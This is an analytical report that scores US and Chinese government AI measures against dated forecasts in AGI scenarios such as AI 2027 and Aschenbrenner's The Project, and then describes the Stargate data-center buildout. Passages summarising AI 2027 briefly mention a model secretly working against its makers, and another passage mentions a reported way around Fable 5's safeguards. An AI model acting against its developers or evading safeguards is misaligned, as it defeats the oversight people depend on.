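# Government AI Mobilization Since 2025 Compared with What AGI Scenarios Assumed

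## What is being compared, and how to score a government measure

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in every cognitive area. Several groups of forecasters have published scenarios, with dates, for how it might arrive. In the best known scenarios, governments take charge between 2026 and 2028. The US government starts a national project or brings private laboratories under its influence, and the Chinese government merges the research and chips of its AI companies. Both governments have been active in AI since January 2025, through plans, permits, contracts and public computing programs. Whether this activity matches what the forecasters expected depends on what one counts, so this section explains the scoring method before the report covers what each government has done.

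A scenario forecast is a dated narrative of how AI development could unfold, offered as a best guess or a plausible path. A prominent example is *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues. The team wrote the story one period at a time until it reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people. The story includes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and a fictional Chinese rival, DeepCent, and each event is dated to a month or a season. The team wanted concrete predictions so that readers could later check who had been right.

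The AI 2027 team thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but its members' median estimates were later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander suggested reading the story as "what an 80th percentile fast scenario looks like". A government step that doesn't happen in the predicted month is therefore weak evidence against the forecast, while a step of the wrong kind is stronger evidence. If very powerful AI arrives and the US government responds by speeding up permits for five rival laboratories, the scenario was wrong about how states behave, whatever the year.

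### What a government can add

Compute is the computing power available for training and running AI models. *AI 2027* attributes about half of AI progress to more compute and about half to better algorithms. Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating point operations (FLOP), which are individual additions and multiplications. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the compute used to train the most notable models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010.

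Fleets of chips need a different unit because chips differ in speed. An H100-equivalent (H100e) is the compute of one Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the ratio by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them make about 2.3 million H100e. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the scenario's hardware supplement, uses much the same method with a slightly different measure of processing speed. Both methods count peak arithmetic and ignore how well the chips work together, which matters particularly for China. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out in the scenario's notes that a fleet of many weaker chips of mixed types strains the network between them and makes training code slower and more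 prone to failure.

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) examined what physical resources the US government could contribute. They assumed a project that the government starts, that combines private AI resources, and that spends the same share of national output as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program did at its peak.

Money is the least distinctive contribution a government can make. When Berg and Ho wrote, Apollo's peak share of US GDP, 0.8 percent, equaled about $244 billion a year, roughly what US companies were already on course to spend on Nvidia hardware. Private spending has since risen. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total worldwide AI capital expenditure in 2026 at approaching $1 trillion a year, equal to about 3 percent of US GDP.

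Chips are harder to add. Dean expects advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory to limit production through 2027, and a government cannot build factories for either in a year. It can have its own orders filled first, but most of the chips it gains this way would come at the expense of other buyers. It has more options for increasing the power supply. The project that Berg and Ho describe would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than the average draw of New York City. Past practice suggests that a plant of over 3 gigawatts takes about five years to build, but they think a determined government could avoid this delay by giving equipment orders priority and taking power from existing plants.

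The remaining measure, merging the laboratories, adds no chips or power but can still change a great deal quickly. Berg and Ho estimate that putting US compute under one organization would multiply the largest project's compute by four or five. They expect a full national project to bring compute scaling forward by two years, with about one of those years coming from the merger alone. *AI 2027* gives pooling more weight. Centralization is China's only advantage in the story apart from the theft of American models, and the strongest economic measure the White House prepares is to give trailing companies' data centers to the leading company.

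This comparison looks at how far a government has centralized AI development rather than how many policies it has issued. Twenty orders that ease construction for everybody leave each laboratory with its own chips and secrets, while a single order that merges two laboratories changes who can train which models.

None of this proves that a merged project would be faster. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) accepts that pooled compute would speed up American work, but says that bureaucracy, less innovation with fewer independent teams, and Chinese countermeasures such as a blockade of Taiwan could offset the gain. It finds the net effect unclear. Berg and Ho add that very large training runs depend on smaller trial runs that must be done in sequence, which takes time however many chips are available. Scenario writers have assumed that centralization helps, but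 whether governments centralize is a separate question that is easier to answer by observation.

### Mobilization, centralization and the leading project

Mobilization is deliberate government action to speed up a country's AI development or deployment. Centralization is the degree to which one government-directed body pays for, owns, commands or pools a country's frontier AI work, where "frontier" means the most capable models of the day. A state can mobilize heavily with little centralization, for instance by offering tax breaks and quick permits to any company. It can also take control without mobilizing. In mid-2026 the US government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, over a reported way around its safeguards. This measure bears on command, but it slowed a product down instead of speeding it up. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing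 Nationalize AI Labs?* treats the episode as a first real test of who decides on a release.

The leading-project share measures the outcome that matters in the scenarios. It is the fraction of a country's AI compute used by its largest AI project. In *AI 2027*, American companies hold 70 percent of the world's compute in August 2027 and OpenBrain uses 20 percent, so the US leading-project share is about 29 percent. If the government carried out its plan to seize the rivals' data centers, OpenBrain would have 50 percent of the world's compute, and the US leading-project share would rise to about 71 percent.

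The share measures use of compute because ownership can be badly misleading. Epoch AI found that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but much of that compute serves cloud customers, advertising and recommendation systems. OpenAI owned very little hardware but rented enough to rank narrowly first among frontier developers by compute used, according to the median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

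A rising share also doesn't prove that a government has acted. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center of about 300,000 H100e owned by its competitor xAI, as part of a deal that Epoch AI reports is worth up to $15 billion a year. That compute changed hands through an ordinary commercial contract. The share can show that compute has gathered in one project, but a scorer has to look at the measures themselves to find out whether a government put it there.

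### Five questions for every measure

1. Who pays: the taxpayer, the companies and their investors, or both?
2. Who owns the data centers, the chips and the resulting models?
3. Who decides what gets trained, when it comes out and who may use it?
4. Does the measure pool compute or research that separate organizations held before?
5. Does it restrict people or information, through security clearances, secrecy rules or limits on publication?

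The questions stay separate because their answers often differ. In a discussion of *Soft Nationalization*, an analysis of how the US government might gain influence over AI laboratories, one of its authors said that owning frontier AI is not the same as controlling it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes an extreme case. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 US law, lets the president prioritize contracts and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense, and the government might use it to monopolize the computing resources that frontier training needs. Nobody outside the government's project could then train a frontier model, but shareholders would still own every company, so a score based only on ownership would show no change. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that lawyers and officials dispute whether this would work in practice,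 especially without Congress or the courts.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists nationalization, an independent government project and a public-private partnership as possible routes to a US national project. These differ in who pays for the project and who owns it, but any of them could either absorb the remaining laboratories or leave them operating separately. The fourth question is therefore needed to distinguish those outcomes.

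Pooling also comes in degrees. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's account of the Chinese half of the scenario, the companies at first share only ideas, later share model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), and by the end split tasks among one another's data centers. An agreement to exchange research findings should score well below a shared training run.

### Four stages

Governments announce more than they build, so each measure is also assigned a stage. A measure is "announced" when an official has publicly stated the intention. It is "ordered" when a signed statute, executive order, ministry directive or contract binds somebody. It is "funded" when a legislature, agency or company has committed money to it, but a target figure in a speech does not count. It is "operating" when it is being carried out, with chips running, researchers at work or permits issued to builders.

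The gap between the last two stages can be large even when everyone is sincere. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that about 16 million of these were running if chips enter use one quarter after sale, or about 12 million if the delay is two quarters. Some measures skip a stage. For example, an order that shortens an environmental review may need no new money. Each score also needs a date, because a measure can fall back to an earlier stage. President Biden's 2023 executive order made companies that trained very large models share the results of their safety tests, but Hastings-Woodhouse recounts that it was no longer in force by the end of January 2025.

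### A range from facilitation to consolidation

The answers place a measure at one of four positions on a scale created for this comparison. It is not an established scale, and other writers divide the range differently. The Cairo Review, for example, describes an escalation from government visibility into the laboratories to conditional permission, then operational integration, and finally nationalization.

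Facilitation is government action that removes obstacles for private builders without paying for, owning or directing what they build. In a purchase, the government buys a product or service, and the company still runs its own research and serves other customers. Under joint direction, government and company share decisions about what the company develops, whose work comes first or who receives the result. Consolidation merges separate companies' computing power, staff or research into one project. Companies can do this among themselves, but it is at the far end of the range only when a government orders or directs it.

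| Position | Who pays | Who owns | Who decides | Pooling | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitation | Company | Company | Company, within the terms of a permit | None | Ordinary law |
| Purchase | Government, for what it orders | Company keeps its laboratory | Company, to the customer's specification | None | Clearances for some staff |
| Joint direction | Government, company or both | Usually the company | Both | None, or reserved capacity | Clearances, secrecy, controlled release |
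| Consolidation | Any mix | Any mix | One leadership under government direction | Rivals' compute, staff or research | Broad secrecy likely |

The answers on decisions and pooling determine a measure's position because they establish whose project the chips are used for. The other three answers add detail about the measure. The positions are ranks with no fixed distance between them, so averaging them across several measures would be meaningless.

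Facilitation can be forceful without centralizing anything, as interstate natural gas pipelines in the United States show. A company decides that a line is worth building, raises the money and owns the pipe. A federal regulator approves or refuses the project and attaches conditions. Its certificate also allows the company to take land from unwilling owners in return for compensation. The state thus compels landowners, but the project remains the company's, and competing pipeline firms keep their own networks and plans.

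A military aircraft is further along the scale. The air force pays for the finished planes, and often for their development, and owns what it receives. The contractor remains a private company with its own engineers, many of whom need clearances. Picking a transport plane that is already on the market counts as a purchase, but if the air force commissions a new fighter, writes the requirements and approves each major change, it shares the direction of the work. Neither case reaches consolidation, because the losing bidder keeps its own design office. This arrangement is close to what forecasters have in mind for America, at least at first. Astral Codex Ten summarizes the early American response in the scenario as a "defense-contractor-like relationship" that stops short of full nationalization.

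### Two choices for the scorer

A scorer has to decide whether to grade the legal text or its execution. The text is dated and public, and two people who grade it should agree, while evidence of execution often comes late and from unnamed officials. But execution can go further than the text or fall short of it. The June 2026 US executive order on frontier models rejects licensing and offers companies a voluntary 30-day route for giving the government access before release. The Cairo Review cites reports that several AI executives nonetheless believe the government expects early access and constant consultation, so cooperation that is voluntary on paper may be close to joint direction in practice. By contrast, the text of the Defense Production Act is broad enough for a near-monopoly on compute, but it is very doubtful whether any president could use it that way.

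The main score should be based on how a measure is carried out, because scenarios describe chips being moved and laboratories merging, and passing a statute doesn't by itself make either happen. The measure's text is also worth recording, and it is a safer basis for a grade where reports of practice rest on rumor.

The scorer must also choose between grading a whole measure and grading only the part that touches frontier AI. Grading the whole avoids having to draw a line between frontier AI and other uses. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* states that it has no definition separating frontier uses of compute from others, such as image and video generation. Data centers built for ordinary business can also change hands in an emergency, and the American contingency plan in the scenario relies on this.

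However, much of the world's AI work happens outside frontier development. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped frontier developers together used less than half of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. A program that puts chatbots into hospitals, or a public supercomputer that spends most of its time on climate models, may score high on government payment and ownership without bringing a frontier model any closer. Counting such programs in full would make a state look far more centralized than its frontier work is. For a comparison with AGI scenarios, only the frontier part of a measure should determine its position on the range. The whole measure should be noted beside the score so that readers who define frontier work differently can rescore it.

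## What the scenarios assumed governments would do, and by when

Forecasters use "nationalization" and "national project" for very different arrangements, so the five questions are as useful for the measures in scenarios as for real ones. Two forecasts describe government steps with dates and enough detail to score: *AI 2027*, from April 2025, and "The Project," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, a long essay published in June 2024 by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. In both, the US government is deeply involved in AGI development by the end of 2028, but they differ on whether rival American laboratories merge and on who pays.

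### China in AI 2027

In AI 2027, China is the first to centralize AI development. In mid-2026 it has 3 million H100e of AI compute, about 12 percent of the world's total and double the amount it had a year earlier. Of the increase, about 450,000 H100e comes from smuggled Nvidia chips, 800,000 from Huawei's domestic chips and 250,000 from legal imports. American export controls and a lack of state support hold Chinese companies back, and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain.

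China's leader has distrusted software companies and favored manufacturing, but hawks in the Communist Party convince him that he can no longer ignore the race to AGI. No disaster or military scare forces the decision. OpenBrain's best model at this point makes the company's algorithmic progress 50 percent faster. The trigger is milder than those behind most of the later American steps, so the Chinese assumption is the easiest to test early.

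The leader orders the nationalization of Chinese AI research. This starts with a mechanism for sharing information among AI companies and grows over a year into a collective, led by DeepCent, whose members share algorithmic insights, data and compute. The state also creates the Centralized Development Zone (CDZ) at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with enough power for the world's largest single-site data center and secure housing and offices to which the researchers will eventually move. From mid-2026, the collective uses almost 50 percent of China's AI compute. Over 80 percent of new chips go to the CDZ, rising to over 90 percent by the end of the year.

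The 50 percent figure is the share of China's compute that belongs to members of the collective in mid-2026. No single project is using all of that compute yet, because pooling deepens gradually and the companies are at first mostly finishing their own work. On the scale from facilitation to consolidation, the arrangement begins as joint direction and becomes consolidation at the end of 2026.

The word "nationalization" could mislead here, because the scenario doesn't describe the state taking ownership of the companies. In it, some companies have already secured chips for other purposes and don't want to give all of their compute to the national effort. A real Chinese program could leave every company privately owned and still match the scenario, provided that the companies pooled their research and chips.

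The CDZ holds 40 percent of China's AI compute by February 2027 (2 million H100e drawing 2 gigawatts) and 60 percent by August (5 million H100e drawing 4 gigawatts). These shares imply a national total of 5 million H100e in February and about 8.3 million in August. China would therefore have to add more than 5 million H100e in about 14 months, after adding 1.5 million in the preceding year.

The forecast of central control therefore depends on a forecast of chip supply. Suppose export controls and weak domestic production held China to 4 million H100e in August 2027. Even if the state sent every new chip to Tianwan, the site would hold only a quarter of national compute, because the older chips are scattered across many small clusters. The share of new chips the state sends to one project is a better test of its intentions than the size of the site.

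Dean's hardware forecast for the scenario assumes the same merger. He expects China's share of world compute to stay at about 12 or 13 percent through 2027, and the proportion of that compute used for AGI work to rise to 90 percent. He calls his forecast of who will have the chips "uncertain but informed" and discusses smuggling, export controls and domestic production, but he gives no argument for the rise to 90 percent. The merger is a guess about politics, and his evidence about chips doesn't make it more likely.

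### The United States in AI 2027

The US government begins as a customer. In late 2026 the Defense Department contracts with OpenBrain for cyber operations, data analysis and research. The department uses its Other Transaction Authority (OTA), which lets US agencies sign research and prototype agreements outside normal procurement rules. The contract has a DX rating, the higher of two priority levels for defense orders. The contract is public, but OpenBrain says little about it, and bureaucracy slows the work.

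In AI 2027, about 50 officials know by January 2027 what OpenBrain's unreleased model, Agent-2, can do. Most are from the White House, the Defense and Energy departments and the federal cybersecurity agency. In February OpenBrain voluntarily presents the model to the National Security Council, because only the executive branch can stop the company and officials might find out anyway. The scenario treats Congress and the courts as too slow to matter.

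The officials are most interested in Agent-2's hacking ability. Someone raises the possibility of nationalizing OpenBrain, and a staffer writes a memo with options ranging from business as usual to full nationalization. Advisers from the technology industry warn the president that nationalization would destroy the source of the gains, and he decides to wait. For now he only adds security requirements to the contract. Chinese spies then steal Agent-2, and the White House adds military and intelligence personnel to OpenBrain's security team.

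In May, when the president's advisers agree that AGI is probably imminent, the contract requires everyone working on OpenBrain's models to get a security clearance within two months. The company sidelines or fires some employees who are foreign, have suspect political views or sympathize with AI safety. Trailing companies adopt some of these measures too.

By August the newest models have made American algorithmic progress 25 times faster. Officials could dismiss a speedup of two or three times as the equivalent of hiring good assistants, but they can't dismiss this one. The White House tightens chip export controls, orders OpenBrain to cut more of its internet connections and wiretaps its employees. It also prepares a secret plan to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to take the trailing companies' data centers and give them to OpenBrain if America's lead is in danger. Because a secret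 plan wouldn't reach even the "announced" stage, an outside observer in August 2027 couldn't check this prediction.

Officials get a formal role in running the project only in October. A whistleblower gives the *New York Times* a memo with evidence that OpenBrain's newest model is working against its makers. The public is furious, Congress issues subpoenas, and the White House is already worried about the company's power. The government amends the contract to create an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. It considers replacing the chief executive but backs down when employees protest.

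This committee moves the US to joint direction. Until then, OpenBrain decides what to train, although the government restricts its staff and data connections. So in the scenario that describes government involvement in the most detail, the US stays at the purchase position for almost a year after the first contract.

The story then splits into two endings. In the race ending, the committee votes 6 to 4 to keep using the suspect model, and the laboratories never merge. The government uses the DPA only in the slowdown ending, where the committee votes to reassess and OpenBrain falls back on a safer but weaker model. To protect the company's shrinking lead, the president uses the law in November 2027 to shut down the AGI projects of the five leading competitors and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain.

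Even here, the law mostly puts a negotiated deal into effect. The competitors' leaders agree to a "form of soft nationalization", accept token payments and don't sue. In return, they and much of their staff join OpenBrain under new leadership. The enlarged committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president. According to the scenario's notes, seizing the data centers without that cooperation would be a huge political and legal nightmare.

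The team found the race ending most plausible, and wrote the slowdown ending afterward to show what might keep humans in control from the same starting point. The race ending is therefore the main forecast, and the United States would match it if its laboratories were still separate at the end of 2027. The forecast does, however, require a shared committee at the leading laboratory.

Government help with large-scale construction comes last. In 2028, in both endings, the United States and China create special economic zones where robot factories can be built without the usual red tape. In the race ending, Wall Street invests trillions of dollars in the zones.

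### How much compute the leading project has

In the August 2027 figures, the leading US project has 29 percent of the country's compute, or 71 percent if the White House carries out its DPA plan. China has 10 percent of the world's compute. DeepCent, its leading project, uses 75 percent of that, with 60 percent in the CDZ and 15 percent elsewhere for less important work.

The story's main text puts DeepCent's share of Chinese compute higher, at "almost all." The lower figure, 75 percent, is the better one to use because it comes from a more specific note. On either figure, China has concentrated its compute far more than the United States, but its leading project is still much smaller. Seventy-five percent of China's 8.3 million H100e is a little over 6 million, while Dean expects the leading American company to average 12 million in the third quarter of 2027.

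An American merger would involve far more hardware than anything China does. Dean puts world compute at about 80 million H100 equivalents (H100e) in late 2027. The DPA plan would raise OpenBrain's share from 20 to 50 percent, a gain of about 24 million H100e, or nearly three times all the AI compute in China in August.

A US share of 29 percent does not depend on government action, so a measured share of around 30 percent would be consistent with ordinary competition. Dean expects OpenAI, his stand-in for the leading company, to go from 5 percent of world compute at the end of 2024 to 20 percent at the end of 2027 as investors and cloud companies build more data centers. He forecasts that Google's AGI effort will then have 16 percent, xAI 12, Anthropic 11 and Meta 6.

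About 70 percent is close to the most that even a full merger could reach. In the slowdown ending, the remaining 20 percent of world compute in American hands is in small clusters, runs critical applications or is too hard to secure. The scenario's unified Chinese and American efforts thus end up with nearly the same share. A real program would have to come near that share before its compute resembled that of a national project in *AI 2027*.

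### How firmly the team held these points

The team did not expect the details to come true. In a note on the Pentagon contract, it writes that it is "not at all confident" that this is the most likely way to finance a collaboration, and that it picked one to be concrete. If the Pentagon used an ordinary procurement contract instead, the forecast would be wrong only on a minor detail.

The dates are not equally reliable. An appendix describes the forecast through 2026 as substantially more grounded than what follows, but that judgment rests on trends in compute, algorithms and benchmark scores. Those trends give no reason to expect a Chinese merger in one year over another. For 2027, the team thought progress from systems that can mostly do a research engineer's job to systems that surpass humans at everything could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. The American steps that year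 respond to what the models can do, so their dates would shift too. If progress that takes one year in the scenario took five, the Oversight Committee would be expected years later.

In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a 2026 interview on the AI risk research podcast AXRP, co-author Lifland said the team tried to write what it thought most likely for the high-level points, including government involvement. It then had to fill in details that it knew were individually unlikely. For example, it chose one hypothesis about the AI systems' goals that it gave a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent.

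Lifland didn't specify which government steps count as high-level. His summary of the plot covers the theft of the model and Washington's growing role but leaves out the merger of the Chinese laboratories. The merger still belongs with the high-level points, because without it DeepCent would have had far less compute to keep its lag at two months. The choice of Tianwan is a detail that could be wrong without affecting anything else.

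He also described a problem with always choosing the likeliest event. An extraordinary event with a 3 percent chance of happening each month would probably happen within several years, but a scenario written this way would never include it. Lifland thinks the team probably should have included more such events. This weakens any claim that *AI 2027* exaggerates what governments would do, because the method leaves out events like abrupt interventions.

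### Aschenbrenner's Project

Aschenbrenner expects more of the United States than the AI 2027 team does. In Situational Awareness he predicts "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He later writes that it will be under way "by late 26/27/28", so his window runs from late 2026 to the end of 2028.

In his account, the US government takes charge and Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power. The leading laboratories merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), which he compares to the voluntary safety commitments AI companies made to the White House in 2023. A core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure location, under extreme vetting and constant monitoring. He also expects a coalition of democracies, modeled on the secret wartime agreement under which Britain and the United States pooled their work on nuclear weapons.

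He adds that this might be literal nationalization, with the military employing the researchers, but it need not be. He imagines something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps through a joint venture of cloud companies, laboratories and the government. In a footnote, he calls this an unprecedented degree of private involvement for a technology on a par with weapons of mass destruction. American companies help make parts for nuclear weapons, but the government never lets them possess a finished one.

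The comparison with Boeing and Lockheed Martin can mislead a scorer, because those companies are competitors with separate engineers and plans, whereas the laboratories in The Project have merged. Large Pentagon contracts with several rival laboratories would fit the comparison without any merger. The merger should decide the score, because two of Aschenbrenner's main reasons for the project depend on it, and separate defense contracts would satisfy neither. He wants superintelligence to be under a single chain of command instead of several chief executives, and he wants American developers to be able to delay a risky training run without a domestic competitor overtaking them.

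In his scenario, a series of shocks triggers the project. Around 2025 or 2026, AI brings big technology companies over $100 billion a year in revenue and outperforms PhDs at raw problem-solving. By 2027 or 2028, AI agents start to widely automate software engineering and other office work. The first terrifying demonstration comes at some point along the way, perhaps a model that helps novices make bioweapons or one that hacks critical systems on its own. Discovering that Chinese spies have infiltrated the laboratories could also start the project, and he thinks this is fairly likely to be a major factor.

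Aschenbrenner expects the government to be late and clumsy and then to move all at once, as it did with Covid and the atomic bomb. In late February 2020 few American officials took Covid seriously, yet within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10 percent of GDP. The atomic bomb took longer. Einstein's letter reached the president in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi got only $6,000 for his research after months of waiting, and the full effort didn't begin until December 1941.

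Under this model, a period of modest government activity is weak evidence against the forecast, because he expects modest activity before the shock. This also makes the forecast hard to refute before its deadline, and even the deadline is not firm, since he describes the open question as "not if but when". The best evidence would come from the government's response to a triggering event. If a model hacked critical systems and Washington responded with new contracts and testing rules while the laboratories remained separate, that would be evidence against his forecast even in 2026.

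Another weakness in the argument is that Aschenbrenner predicts a government project but spends most of the chapter explaining why one is necessary. He argues that startups can't keep out Chinese spies, chief executives shouldn't command such weapons, and regulation is too slow. Governments often fail to do what is necessary, but he asserts that officials will see superintelligence as he does once it is close. The Covid example supports only part of this. It shows that Congress can spend trillions quickly, but the companies involved didn't have to merge.

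Aschenbrenner's forecast therefore differs substantially from *AI 2027*. In that scenario's more likely ending, private investors keep paying, Congress does not get involved and the laboratories remain separate. American allies get limited access to the best models only in August 2027. Aschenbrenner expects huge public spending, a vote in Congress and a merged laboratory backed by the allies. The spending is the easiest part of his forecast to check, because an appropriation of trillions would be hard to hide.

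### Scenarios that do not predict a government takeover

Other groups have treated centralization as an open question. *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), from the American policy research organization RAND, describes eight possible futures. In "The New '90s", centralized AGI development strengthens the United States while others trail. In "Cold War 2", decentralized development strengthens America's rivals, especially China. In "The Corked Bottle", the world halts AGI development after a large-scale AI malfunction.

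RAND sorts the eight futures by how centralized AGI development is and by its geopolitical outcome, and describes the effects it examines as "perhaps unlikely but significant". The futures are meant to get policymakers thinking, so none of them is a forecast. Evidence that American laboratories remain separate would make "The New '90s" a less accurate description of the present, but it wouldn't prove RAND wrong.

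*Advanced AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), has five core scenarios with two possible endings each. The scenarios differ in whether progress is fast or gradual and whether development is centralized or decentralized. "Centralized" means that a single dominant actor does most of the advanced development. That actor could be a private company, so a scenario can count as centralized even if no government has acted. The term is closer in meaning to the leading-project share than to the scale from facilitation to consolidation.

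In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario can be mistaken for a forecast because it is a detailed, step-by-step story like the group's earlier *AI 2027*. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing it on the Effective Altruism Forum, describe a verified deal between the two countries to ban runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves.

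The group calls the plan a recommendation that is plausible enough to aim for, and Scott Alexander calls it a wish list in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The absence of such a deal therefore shouldn't count as a failed prediction. The governments in *AI 2040* also have a different goal. They take more control over AI to slow it down, which is a form of command without mobilization by the definitions used here.

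Alexander also credits *AI 2027* with having predicted "something like the fight over Fable", presumably the temporary US restriction on Anthropic's Fable 5. That is generous, because although the scenario includes clearances, wiretaps and an Oversight Committee, its government never restricts access to a model that is already public. The restriction supports the broad expectation that officials would interfere in a frontier laboratory's decisions, but it doesn't match any of the scenario's dated steps.

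The table therefore covers only the dated steps in *AI 2027* and The Project. "Not stated" means that the forecasters left the question open.

| Assumption | Country | Date | Trigger | Answers to the five questions | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies share research on state orders (*AI 2027*) | China | Mid-2026 | Party hawks warn about the AGI race | Pays: not stated. Owns: companies. Decides: state and companies. Pools: ideas. Restricts: secure site planned | Joint direction |
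| DeepCent-led collective shares models and data centers (*AI 2027*) | China | End of 2026 | The same order, as cooperation deepens | Pays: not stated. Owns: not stated. Decides: DeepCent, under the state. Pools: research and compute. Restricts: secure site planned | Consolidation |
| CDZ holds 40 percent, then 60 percent, of national compute (*AI 2027*) | China | February and August 2027 | State sends most new chips to one site | Pays: not stated. Owns: not stated. Decides: DeepCent, under the state. Pools: compute. Restricts: isolated, secured site | Consolidation |
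| Pentagon signs an OTA contract with OpenBrain (*AI 2027*) | US | Late 2026 | Not stated | Pays: Pentagon, for what it orders. Owns: OpenBrain. Decides: OpenBrain. Pools: nothing. Restricts: little | Purchase |
| President defers nationalization and tightens security (*AI 2027*) | US | February 2027 | Agent-2's hacking ability, then its theft | Pays: as before. Owns: OpenBrain. Decides: OpenBrain. Pools: nothing. Restricts: security terms and government security staff | Purchase |
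| Staff need security clearances (*AI 2027*) | US | May 2027 | AGI seems imminent and secrets still leak | Pays: as before. Owns: OpenBrain. Decides: OpenBrain. Pools: nothing. Restricts: clearances for all who work on the models | Purchase |
| White House prepares to use the DPA (*AI 2027*) | US | August 2027 | Research runs 25 times faster | If used: Pays: not stated. Owns: not stated. Decides: not stated. Pools: rivals' data centers. Restricts: heavy security | Consolidation, if used |
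| Officials join an Oversight Committee (*AI 2027*) | US | October 2027 | Leaked memo and fear of OpenBrain's power | Pays: not stated. Owns: OpenBrain. Decides: company and government. Pools: nothing. Restricts: clearances and secrecy | Joint direction |
| DPA merger (*AI 2027*, slowdown ending only) | US | November 2027 | OpenBrain's lead shrinks | Pays: OpenBrain, token sums. Owns: OpenBrain. Decides: executives and officials, overseen by the president. Pools: rivals' compute and staff. Restricts: extreme security | Consolidation |
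| The Project (Situational Awareness) | US | Late 2026 to 2028 | Agreement that AGI is near, a frightening demonstration or Chinese espionage | Pays: Congress, trillions. Owns: perhaps a joint venture. Decides: government at the helm. Pools: leading laboratories. Restricts: secure site, vetting and monitoring | Consolidation |

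## Stargate and the private data-center buildout

On January 21, 2025, his first full day in office, President Trump hosted the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank at the White House, where they announced the Stargate Project. No other American measure since then has looked so much like the start of a national AGI project, because a president was presenting a $500 billion program for a single laboratory. The government had not promised any money, but some reporters thought it was funding the program. Shrivell, in *Donald Trump*, an article for the Australian outlet The Nightly, called Stargate one of the biggest US government investments in history.

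### What the companies and the president promised

OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) describes Stargate as a new company that "intends to invest" $500 billion over four years in AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States. It would begin deploying $100 billion immediately. At the White House, SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, also described the $500 billion as a goal, according to Fortune (2025). Trump was less careful and said the company would invest "$500 billion at least", according to Just Security's *What Just Happened*.

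Stargate's first shareholders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm backed by sovereign wealth. SoftBank took responsibility for the finances and OpenAI for operations (AIwire, *Stargate Project Launches with $500B AI Investment Led by SoftBank and OpenAI*, 2025). Through MGX, Stargate had state-backed money from the beginning, but none from the US government.

Trump offered to help with electricity. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Hosts Tech Titans at Press Conference Linking Energy and AI* (2025) quotes him as saying, "I'm going to help a lot through emergency declarations," and reports his suggestion that the companies could generate power at their own plants. MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, noted that he gave no details. The companies' plans for Stargate and Trump's help had both only been announced that day, and only the companies' plans had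 a dollar figure.

President Trump did not start Stargate. Son, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Oracle's Larry Ellison credited him with helping make it possible, but PBS noted that the project dated to 2024 and that construction was already under way. Workers began clearing land in Abilene, Texas, in May 2024, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*.

### What was running by late 2026

When OpenAI and Oracle agreed in July 2025 to develop another 4.5 gigawatts, OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* restated the January commitment as $500 billion for 10 gigawatts. Fortune (2025) reported that the partners added five sites in September 2025, bringing the plans to nearly 7 gigawatts and more than $400 billion over three years. By April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted seven US sites with over 9 gigawatts planned. That is enough to power the equivalent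 of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, as much computing capacity as chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

These gigawatts measure total facility power, which includes cooling and lighting. Companies often quote IT power, which covers only the computing equipment. Abilene's 1.2 gigawatts of total power correspond to 824 megawatts of IT power, so mistaking total power for IT power would make the site look almost 50% larger than it is.

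| Site | Planned total power (GW) | Developer | Hardware owner | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 | Crusoe | Oracle | Six of eight buildings delivered by September 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | Vantage | Oracle | Nothing online in July 2026; state permit for a gas plant in November |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | STACK | Oracle | Under construction in September 2026 |
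| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | SB Energy | SoftBank | First building due by October 2026 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | Vantage | Oracle | Foundation work in February 2026 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | Related Digital | Oracle | Foundation work in March 2026 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 | SoftBank and Foxconn | SoftBank | Some land cleared by February 2026 |

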